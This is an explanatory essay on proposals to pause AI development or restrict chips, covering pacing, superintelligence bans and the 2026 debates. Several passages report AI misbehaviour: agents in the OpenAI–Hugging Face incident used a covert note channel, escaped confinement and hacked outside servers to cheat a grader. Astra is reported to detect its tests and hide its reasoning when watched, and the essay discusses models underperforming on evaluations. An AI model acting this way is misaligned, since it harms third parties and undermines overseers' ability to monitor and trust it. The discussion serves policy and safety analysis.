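# Pausing AI Development and Restricting Advanced Chips: Would Stringent Regulation Improve Safety?

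## What a pause and a chip restriction would do, and how the dispute developed

Pausing the development of artificial intelligence (AI) and restricting the chips it needs are among the strictest measures under discussion for general-purpose AI. Supporters want to lower the chance of a catastrophe in which AI systems escape human control, people use AI to make biological weapons, or states competing for the technology go to war. At worst the harm would be existential, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many people who take that danger seriously want a pause, but others who are just as concerned think a pause or a chip embargo would increase it. The measures act on different ingredients of an AI model.

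### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In late 2026 the leading ones come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A developer makes one in a training run, which combines chips, data and algorithms (the methods by which a model learns). During the run the chips repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In pretraining, which comes first and usually takes the most computing, the model acquires its basic abilities by learning to predict a vast body of text and other data. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. It is separate from training, but largely the same chips can do both.

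Engineers measure the computation in a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six FLOP per parameter for each token (word fragment) in the data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 475 years to do this, while ten thousand such chips would take about 17 days.

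That arithmetic explains much of the regulators' interest in chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make computing power practical to regulate. Large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical objects, so a government can keep them from a particular buyer far more easily than it can withhold data, algorithms or finished models, which can be copied. Officials can count chips and the operations they perform. And a handful of companies dominate the key steps of the supply chain, including chip design, fabrication, and the production of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

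A FLOP count measures the computation used to train a model, however, and is only a rough guide to what the model can do. As algorithms improve, developers can train a more capable model with the same number of operations, so a limit that a legislature sets today will permit more capable models each year.

### What each measure would stop

Six measures recur in the debate, and people often argue about one while their opponents have another in mind.

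| Measure | What it would stop | What it would leave legal |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Training runs above a set limit, for a period or until a condition holds | Existing models, new uses of them, and training below the limit |
| Pacing | Capability gains that outrun safety work | Training of stronger models, more slowly or after checks |
| Conditional ban on superintelligence | Development of systems far beyond human ability, until set conditions hold | Everything short of that, including new frontier models |
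| Denying chip exports to rivals | Sales of advanced chips to certain countries | Training of any size at home and in friendly countries |
| Monitoring all large chip users | Nothing by itself, though secret training runs become harder | Any use that no other rule forbids |
| Halting production of training-capable chips | Growth in the stock of such chips | Use of the chips that already exist, and production of weaker ones |

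Even supporters of a pause use the word to mean different things. In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about pausing AI among people who all considered it dangerous. According to *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on the debate, they partly agreed on what a successful pause would involve. Governments would ban models that took more training compute than, say, GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Smaller models and new applications would stay legal or go before a regulator similar to the US Food and Drug Administration. States would enforce the ban at home by monitoring high-performance chips, and abroad by refusing to export them. Chip restrictions are therefore debated both as policies in their own right and as the means of enforcing a pause.

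The debaters disagreed about when a pause should start and how long it should last. One proposal is a six-month pause that starts immediately. Another would start just before dangerous AI arrives and last no longer than the top developers' lead over their rivals. A third would last until a working regulator exists, and the most severe is a total stop with no end date.

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), makes a different proposal, called pacing. Companies could continue training models but would take enough time to safeguard and align them (make them pursue what their developers and users intend), and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, counts limits on a company's inputs as pacing, such as limits on its compute or its use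 of AI to automate research. It does not count a rule that makes companies hold back finished models for testing, because capabilities inside the company keep growing in the meantime.

The inputs a rule covers can matter as much as its strictness. In August 2026 OpenAI placed extra security restrictions on Astra, the model it was then preparing for release. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the reinforcement-learning work the company analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent the following week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the loss. These figures cover only one week at one company, but they suggest that a limit on one class of model will move chips to other work and leave few idle.

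A conditional ban on superintelligence defines the systems it prohibits by their abilities. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for such a ban until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely, and strong public support for it. According to Yicai's Chinese news report *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), OpenAI proposed a looser limit on 30 November 2026, an adjustable ceiling on how far a system may exceed human intelligence, which would move as safety techniques mature. A regulator can apply a compute limit before training starts by estimating the run's FLOP, but under either of these proposals it would have to wait for at least a partly trained model before testing what it can do.

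Export denial is the only one of the three chip measures that targets particular countries. The United States already applies it to China, and someone can favour it while opposing every kind of pause at home. Monitoring applies to every large user, whoever owns the chips. It lets a government identify who could carry out a large training run. A pause would require that knowledge, but collecting it does not commit anyone to a pause. A production halt is the least selective of the three. Companies could keep training with the chips they have, but the halt would cut off the supply of new chips for inference as well as training.

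### From the open letter to AI that builds AI

The proposal for a pause entered public debate in March 2023, a week after the release of GPT-4. In an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and suggested using training compute as a proxy for power. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk.

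Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who work on AI ethics, argued that the letter neglected present misuse in favour of hypothetical threats, as The Indian Express recalled in 2026. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, criticised the letter for lacking technical detail about where a pause was needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt. The organisers of the September debate could not find one participant to defend a plain six-month pause, although many had signed the letter. Astral Codex Ten describes the letter as a compromise between positions, and says people signed it to show support for one of them. No pause followed. Companies spent heavily on larger data centres, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

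Worry about what was happening inside AI companies, before any release, revived the idea in 2026. On 7 April Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 4 June the company warned of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors that then do the same. It reported that its Claude models now wrote more than 80 percent of the code for its systems, up from low single digits before early 2025. It suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development, but Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* found few specifics in the proposal.

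When OpenAI published its own figures in September, it conceded that volume of code is a poor measure of research progress. By mid-August, AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, were putting in 3.1 workdays for every workday of OpenAI's human researchers. But more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. By these figures, people were still directing the research and AI was speeding it up, which is well short of AI that improves itself unaided. OpenAI also acknowledged that it did not yet know how to reach that point safely.

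### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

A concrete example of this worry arose in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It had reduced its usual safeguards and confined each agent to an isolated virtual computer. The main test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on these tasks began to look for ways to cheat. In May, agents in earlier training runs had discovered that they could leave one another notes in a shared internal software service and reach the internet through it. Staff rebuilt the service in early July after an outage, without understanding what the notes meant. By 8 July, agents had the channel working again.

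Over the next few days, the agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. They also took control of a customer's application on another platform, Modal, and later of a research cluster belonging to OpenAI itself. According to Greenblatt (2026), who reported on an investigation by the non-profits METR and Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents used the channel between 7 and 13 July and 700 joined the attack. Some agents declined to take part. The attack did not help those that did, because OpenAI's grader did not perform the check they were trying to defeat. OpenAI discovered the activity after a security alert on 19 July and disclosed it publicly two days later.

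The known damage was small. Hugging Face said the intruder reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that it had found no sign of tampering with its public models, according to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI said its customers were unaffected. Outsiders cannot fully check the story because OpenAI limited the investigators to one week of an episode that lasted two months, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

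Specialists disagreed about whether the system had gone rogue. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that it had not, and that it had cheated at its task. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, though he did not suggest that the model had formed malicious goals. OpenAI had not been running its existing monitoring system on these tests. It found that the monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

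The episode also shows how much the choice of measure matters. The agents did all this before any release, so a rule that only delayed releases would not have stopped them. A compute limit may not have stopped them either. The model mainly responsible was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another of the models under test, and a pause that applied only to larger runs would not have covered it.

### The calls to slow down

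OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company cited the incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety standards, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). By then, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to help build the means of slowing down. Their statement, described in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, did not request a pause. Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind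 endorsed its direction, The Indian Express reported.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining its next flagship model from November to January at the earliest. Smaller research runs continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same day, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. The company heads now support slowing down, and the delays they have imposed on themselves so far are weeks long.

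### The question in dispute

The test of a measure is whether it lowers the total chance of catastrophe compared with what would otherwise happen, that is, whether P(catastrophe | measure) < P(catastrophe | no measure).

The total risk has to include every route to disaster. In an invented example, a pause cuts the chance of losing control of AI from 10 percent to 6 but raises the chance of a catastrophic war from 1 percent to 3. If the two outcomes are mutually exclusive, the total risk falls from 11 percent to 9, so the pause is worthwhile by this measure. If the risk of war rose to 6 percent instead, the total would be 12 percent and the pause would do harm. The estimate of risk under a pause must also reflect how governments would carry it out, including evasion and the possibility of early collapse. The estimate without a pause should include the export controls and voluntary delays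 that would happen anyway, rather than assume an unrestrained race.

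## The case for halting frontier training

Advocates of a halt believe that training ever stronger models is so dangerous that even an imperfect stop would lower the total risk. Their writings differ in detail, but most rely on some form of this argument:

1. Nobody has a method that reliably aligns AI systems more capable than people.
2. Companies are raising capabilities faster than researchers are learning to make them safe.
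3. A failure with such a system could be irreversible, so developers cannot learn by trial and error.
4. No company or state can safely stop alone while its rivals continue.
5. Governments should therefore halt frontier training together.

The argument also assumes that such systems are coming. *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, predicts that companies will probably build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years. If progress stalled well short of that, a halt would have much less to prevent.

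### Alignment and the pace of safety work

The claim about alignment has a stronger and a weaker version. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and again in its online supplement *Can a technology really be stopped?*, that a superintelligence built with anything like modern methods would kill everyone. The AI Futures Project makes the weaker claim that companies have no adequate plan for controlling such a system and expect to work one out along the way. Its members put the chance that misaligned AI causes human extinction at 10 to 30 percent, according to the Hungarian news report Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026). Someone who finds a 10 percent risk of extinction intolerable could support a halt without accepting the stronger claim.

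The best evidence for the weaker claim concerns testing. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes career advice and interviews about AI risk, describes the safety tests of OpenAI's Astra. The model detected that it was being tested about half the time, so its good behaviour revealed little about what it would do elsewhere. Testers can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, but Astra wrote much less of it when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. These results don't show that Astra was dangerous, but if these methods cannot settle the question for Astra, a developer could fail to align a much stronger model and not find out.

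Some researchers inside the companies are worried too. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, Boaz Barak of OpenAI expects the current path to end in a loss of control. Barak proposes that people keep control by having well-aligned AI systems monitor the others. His proposal depends on limiting how fast AI advances, and he has not found a good way to do that.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei is more hopeful, writing of the risks that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Zvi quotes and disputes this passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He grants that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social effects, but doubts that this will carry over to superintelligence. Amodei also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2040*, wants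 to prevent the development of existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to make it safe. Much of the disagreement between pacing and pausing is about who bears the burden of proof. While it remains unknown whether AI can be built safely, Amodei's rule permits training and Lifland's forbids it.

Whether safety work is falling behind is harder to measure, because capability and safety have no common unit. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes between progress in safety techniques, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain development. On this scheme, a developer needs more restraint when its safety techniques and evaluations are worse. The Astra tests suggest that evaluation is already weak, and OpenAI's figures on its research agents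 show that AI is speeding up the work that produces stronger models.

The companies answer that AI will also speed up safety research. It may, but developers would have to trust a model's alignment research before they could establish that the model is aligned. Lifland has considered these plans and still does not think anyone is a year or two from aligning superintelligence with high confidence.

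### Failure without a second attempt

Engineers ordinarily make a technology safer by studying its failures. An AI system able to take control could stop its developers from correcting it or switching it off, leaving them no chance to apply what they learned from the first serious failure. Methods tested only on weaker models would have to work the first time on a much stronger one. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi attributes to Yudkowsky the view that alignment means hitting a very precise target on the first try. Zvi is not fully convinced, but he considers this view a reasonable basis for expecting disaster.

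In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, economics blogger Nicholas Decker compares a dangerous AI to a cancer. Such an AI would have to evade the AI systems monitoring it for long enough to do something catastrophic, such as using biological weapons. On this view, companies can reduce the risk incrementally by spending more on monitoring and by delaying whenever a risky situation comes up.

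The Hugging Face incident is consistent with both views. OpenAI's agents escaped their confinement, but people caught them and the known damage was small. That fits Decker's view, but Yudkowsky and Soares would also expect people to recover from failures of systems this weak. Their predictions differ from Decker's only for systems that nobody has built yet. Yudkowsky and Soares add that there may be no warning shots before the fatal failure, or that governments may respond badly to the ones they get.

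### Why nobody wants to stop first

There is fairly direct evidence that competition discourages restraint. 80,000 Hours observes that a company that holds back a model can lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals within weeks. In 2025, OpenAI stated in its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

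Kokotajlo took a straw poll at a talk to about 100 people, roughly 40 percent of whom worked at frontier AI companies. He asked how far ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up to proceed more safely. Qubit reports that the typical answers were three months and a third of the lead, which would allow about one month of extra caution. A show of hands is weak evidence, but many of those voting had inside knowledge of the companies.

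These facts explain why companies do not stop training on their own, but they do not show that doing so would be unsafe. Some supporters of a halt deny that it would be.

The argument depends mostly on the claims about alignment and irreversibility. If developers knew how to align a superhuman system, or could recover from getting it wrong, rapid progress alone would not justify a halt. The pace of safety work determines how urgent a halt is. The claim about unilateral halts determines who has to stop, and if it is false, the case for each company and country to stop becomes stronger. Even if all four claims are true, governments should impose a joint halt only if they can enforce it without creating worse dangers.

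The AI Futures Project has another reason for wanting a halt, which would apply even if a company solved alignment. It expects that a handful of people, or one person, would then control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months.

### What the different groups are asking for

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban research and development on advanced AI until someone finds a way forward that does not kill everyone. People could keep using today's chatbots and self-driving cars, and developers could build narrow medical AI with adequate oversight. The two think the United States has over-regulated drugs, housing and nuclear power, and they cite those cases as evidence that governments can slow a technology when they want to. The examples support that claim, but they mostly concern one country regulating its own industries, which is easier than persuading rival powers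 to give up a military and economic advantage.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) turns a similar position into a draft treaty. The treaty would postpone superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, a delay of "potentially decades". The authors do not expect governments to adopt it soon, and they propose stages leading up to the full agreement.

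The October 2025 statement on superintelligence is less detailed and attracted a much wider range of signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the businessman Richard Branson, Prince Harry, and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. One of its two conditions for lifting the proposed prohibition is strong public support, which could be hard to win because two thirds of Americans already think AI is moving too fast, according to 80,000 Hours.

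The statement would not stop companies from training models well short of superintelligence. People who think developers cannot predict which training run will produce superintelligence have a reason to want an earlier halt. In September 2026, legislators in the British Parliament and the US Congress introduced bills to ban superintelligence, but no government has enacted such a ban.

PauseAI, a campaign group founded by the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma in Utrecht in 2023, wants a temporary pause on training the most powerful general-purpose AI systems. It also wants an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Developers could resume training only if they could guarantee safety, and could deploy a model only once it had no dangerous capabilities. If "guarantee" means certainty, the pause could become permanent, because no engineering field offers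 certainty.

PauseAI also wants advanced AI to be under democratic control. Its street presence has been modest so far. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the founder of its US branch spoke at a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A, one of a set of plans it offers for the United States. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop new training runs while they account for each other's chips. Research resumes in 2030, slowly and in public, until AI matches top human experts in every field in 2035. Developers then stop raising capabilities while researchers work on alignment, and a cautious advance to superintelligence begins in 2040. Hamamoto (2026) reports the project's estimates for each plan in *What Is AI 2040?*, an article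 from a Japanese consultancy.

| Plan | What the United States would do | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agree a verified slowdown with China and others | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotage China's AI programme and spend the longer lead on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slow its own companies through regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
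| C | Leave the leading company to spend some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S | Halt capability progress for at least a few years | No estimate | No estimate | Counted under "other" |

The two outcome columns are Lifland's own estimates and assume that the country attempts each plan from early 2029. He has little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. He still estimates a 28 percent chance of an AI takeover under the plan he recommends. He gives no estimate for Plan S, so his figures can't be used to judge whether a long halt would be better than a slowdown. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the scenario, one co-author conceded that Plan S might be better than Plan A.

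Lifland put these plans in order in a December 2026 reply to Amodei. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate Plan A or Plan S. He would resume only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless. He would then turn to Plan B, going as slowly as possible without losing to China. Plan B could undo much of what the pause had achieved. *AI 2040* itself considers the risk of war under that plan high.

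### Why these authors think pacing is not enough

In a comment that Zvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the AI safety writer Daniel Eth compares pausing AI development to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing it to declining to attach a rocket engine. Someone who believes development is already moving too fast will therefore want a pause.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports many of Amodei's proposals. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. His main objection is that he thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If the United States slowed down only within that lead, it would use the lead up before the work was done, so he considers an international agreement likely to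 be necessary. Amodei, as Lifland reads him, seems to think domestic measures could suffice.

They also disagree about what should trigger a delay. Amodei would let the government block a model whose risks are unacceptable. Lifland agrees, but expects contested judgement calls, given the state of risk-assessment science. He prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may devote to AI research, which does not require anyone to judge how dangerous a particular model is. He also likes Amodei's proposal to bar a company from using a new frontier model to improve its successors for 60 to 90 days. But he wants a longer wait, because his group's modelling suggests that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone fully automated AI research by only about two months.

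*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) rejects the approach more completely. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, imagines a car travelling at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 does not make the drive safe, because the driver does not know where the edge is. Anthropic had committed to a waiting period of only 14 days. Häggström calculates that if six more generations of models separate self-improving AI from a point of no return, the total delay would be 6 × 14 = 84 days. He calls even this optimistic, since it assumes that no progress happens during the waits and that no methods pile up for use afterwards.

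The calculation fairly measures how small the commitment is, though it assumes six generations. The fog metaphor is less complete because it has only one car, and Amodei's reason for not stopping is that other drivers would carry on towards the same edge. Häggström replies that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever the others do.

### How long a halt should last, and what the time is for

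Supporters of a halt disagree by decades about how long it should last. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, propose roughly ten years, enforced through chips that cannot practically train new models. The AI Futures Project's scenario also delays superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. A participant in its online discussion, from an organisation that helped produce the scenario, preferred restrictions on computing power that might gain 15 to 30 years.

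Part of the disagreement is about how people would use the time. Another participant wanted a long halt to raise human intelligence, so that more capable people could decide whether to build superintelligence at all. A participant who had co-written the scenario answered that enhancement on that scale was almost impossible within 30 years and that enhanced people might just race faster, and expected more from better public reasoning and tools such as reliable lie detectors. Someone who expects alignment research to succeed in a decade also has little reason to ask for a 30-year halt.

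A limit on training also leaves open whether to restrict the spread of algorithmic discoveries. One commenter feared that researchers would publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted legal limits on spreading such discoveries. The AI Futures Project instead recommends making almost all AI research public, so that outsiders could spot dangers, and slowing algorithmic progress in other ways. An author replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to assess the risks. Another participant pointed out that if only the US and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it without the other's knowledge.

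Katja Grace, an AI researcher and forecaster, is not very worried that a halt might never end, because she thinks society is unlikely to forget about a technology with so much to offer (*Live disagreements with people around me*, 2026).

### Whether one side should stop first

The sharpest dispute within this camp in late 2026 was over a position that Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, called "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". As he defined it, supporters believe that companies worried about alignment should stop even if their rivals don't, that worried employees should resign, and that a worried country should restrict AI even if others keep racing.

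Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. In that case, he wants safety-minded companies to be in the lead, so that they can stop late and use their lead to work on alignment. He thinks a really good version of this fallback would have a more than 90 percent chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, called it "extremely wild" to expect a lead of six to twelve months to be enough to solve alignment. They again disagree about how hard alignment is. Zvi grants that many of the good outcomes may depend on the fallback, but thinks public resignations would make a global pause more likely.

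Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the fallback on moral grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He argues that it is the same in practice as an openly nationalist race, since under both, people who consider themselves the good side should build powerful AI first. If every party reasoned this way, all of them would race.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, makes a more moderate proposal in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). He suggests that one frontier company stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if its pause does not lead others to pause. The company could define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else. Irving does not think it would necessarily be easier to get a company to promise to pause only if others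 do, because the company would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions. Lifland's plan for the United States is similar in that the country would stop first and resume if the other side did not join. Both plans would limit the losses from stopping alone, provided that the party that paused could still catch up.

### The charge of speculation

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that the whole case rests on a poor idea of intelligence. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises until it becomes omniscience. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that he doesn't need this idea. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3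 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that if the trend continues, some later model will be more intelligent than people. This is a good answer to the claim that the concept of superhuman AI is incoherent, but it does little to show whether such a system would be misaligned, which needs a separate argument.

Decker's version of the objection is that he sees no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least the next three years. Even if he is right, governments could easily spend that long negotiating a treaty, and three years is within the AI Futures Project's range of one to ten years for the arrival of smarter-than-human AI.

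Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection that a halt would sacrifice AI's benefits by arguing that nobody can enjoy the benefits of a superintelligence that kills them. This reply depends on their stronger claim about alignment. Grace argues that regulating AI too much would do minuscule harm compared with regulating it too little, an argument that allows for more uncertainty. A halt is worthwhile if r × L > c, where r is the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, L is the harm a catastrophe would do, and c is the harm done by the delay. When L is human extinction, even a small r can outweigh a large c. But the inequality fails if r is zero or negative, as safety-minded opponents of a pause believe.

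Better tests would weaken the case for a halt the most. Researchers could train some models to have hidden aims and ask a separate team to identify them. If such teams succeeded reliably, even as models grew stronger and could detect the test, it would be much harder to argue that nobody can tell whether alignment has worked. A record of companies holding back models that failed safety tests would also be evidence against a halt, though the release of Astra is evidence for one. A long plateau in AI's contribution to AI research would weaken the case too, because it would give safety researchers time to catch up without a ban.

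Irreversibility is the hardest premise to test, because the decisive evidence would come from a system already able to take control. The closest substitute is testing whether developers can keep containing agents that try to escape as those agents become more capable, which OpenAI failed to do in July 2026.

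## The case for slowing down without stopping

Dario Amodei shares many of the fears behind calls for a halt. In September 2026 he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly because risk prevention was no longer keeping up. He thinks they can do this while still training new models. Most of the detailed proposals for pacing since then have built on his two essays or disputed them.

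### Why 2026 and not 2023

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when the open letter proposed one in 2023, because researchers could not have done much with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares slowing down to study their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can observe and try to correct. He thinks alignment researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them even a year or two more before models reached critical levels of capability.

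The comparison with bacteria applies only to laboratory research. Governments could have spent the years since 2023 setting up a testing agency and working out how to verify a slowdown, and neither task needs a very capable model.

Amodei changed his mind because AI's growing role in building its successors had made progress much faster since about the summer of 2026, and because of the Hugging Face incident. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Milder incidents had occurred at other companies, including his own, and he wants every developer to act as if OpenAI's incident had happened to it.

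Anthropic had already been moving in this direction. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that laws requiring companies to publish their safety practices were no longer enough. The same month, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory testing, which went further than President Trump's executive order on AI. The new element in September was deliberately slowing capability gains.

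### What the time is for, and why he would not stop

NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei sets four priorities for the extra time. Companies would fix weaknesses in their operations, such as in monitoring and in confining agents. They would also work on alignment, on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and on tests that models cannot evade.

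A short delay should help most with operations, such as applying the monitoring that OpenAI had left off its hacking tests. Alignment and interpretability are open research problems, and nobody knows whether a year or two is enough to solve them. Zvi thinks Amodei's position depends on believing that good operations and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Amodei gives several reasons for not stopping altogether. He expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks developers can build AI safely, and that well-built AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. He also fears that authoritarian states would build it first.

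Amodei has another reason for keeping Anthropic at the frontier, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Zvi likes the recruiting effect but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he does not think the effect justifies the acceleration.

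The fear of authoritarian states is a reason not to slow down or stop, unless the United States can slow down and stay ahead. Amodei would protect the lead with export controls on chips, better security against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

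### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's first mechanism would always be in effect. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the same access as an employee. Bank regulators similarly place supervisors inside some banks. The evaluators would examine training processes as well as finished models, check whether the company was following its stated safety practices, and report incidents. They could publish their findings independently, with some limits for confidentiality and security.

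Anthropic committed to this in September and has since begun working with such evaluators. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. The White House has advocated similar steps across the industry in a document called the Accord on Super Intelligence.

Evaluators of this kind can report a problem but cannot order a company to stop. A company that wanted to weaken the arrangement could choose a friendly evaluator, steer it away from sensitive projects or stretch the confidentiality exceptions. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let outside investigators see only one week of what had happened. A law could prevent much of this by setting the terms of access and letting someone other than the company choose the evaluators.

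### Mandatory testing and the power to block

Under the law that Amodei outlined in November, frontier companies would assess a new model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally. Smaller companies would be exempt. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would then run their own tests, covering biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. If the risk to the public was unacceptable, the government could block the model's training, internal use or release. Because the law would cover internal use, it could apply to episodes like the Hugging Face incident. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process so that these decisions are not arbitrary or secretive.

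A company could game the tests by training its model to underperform on them. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests two ways to catch this. Testers could train the model further on the relevant tasks, which should bring out hidden abilities, and automated auditors could search the company's research for signs that it had trained the model to underperform.

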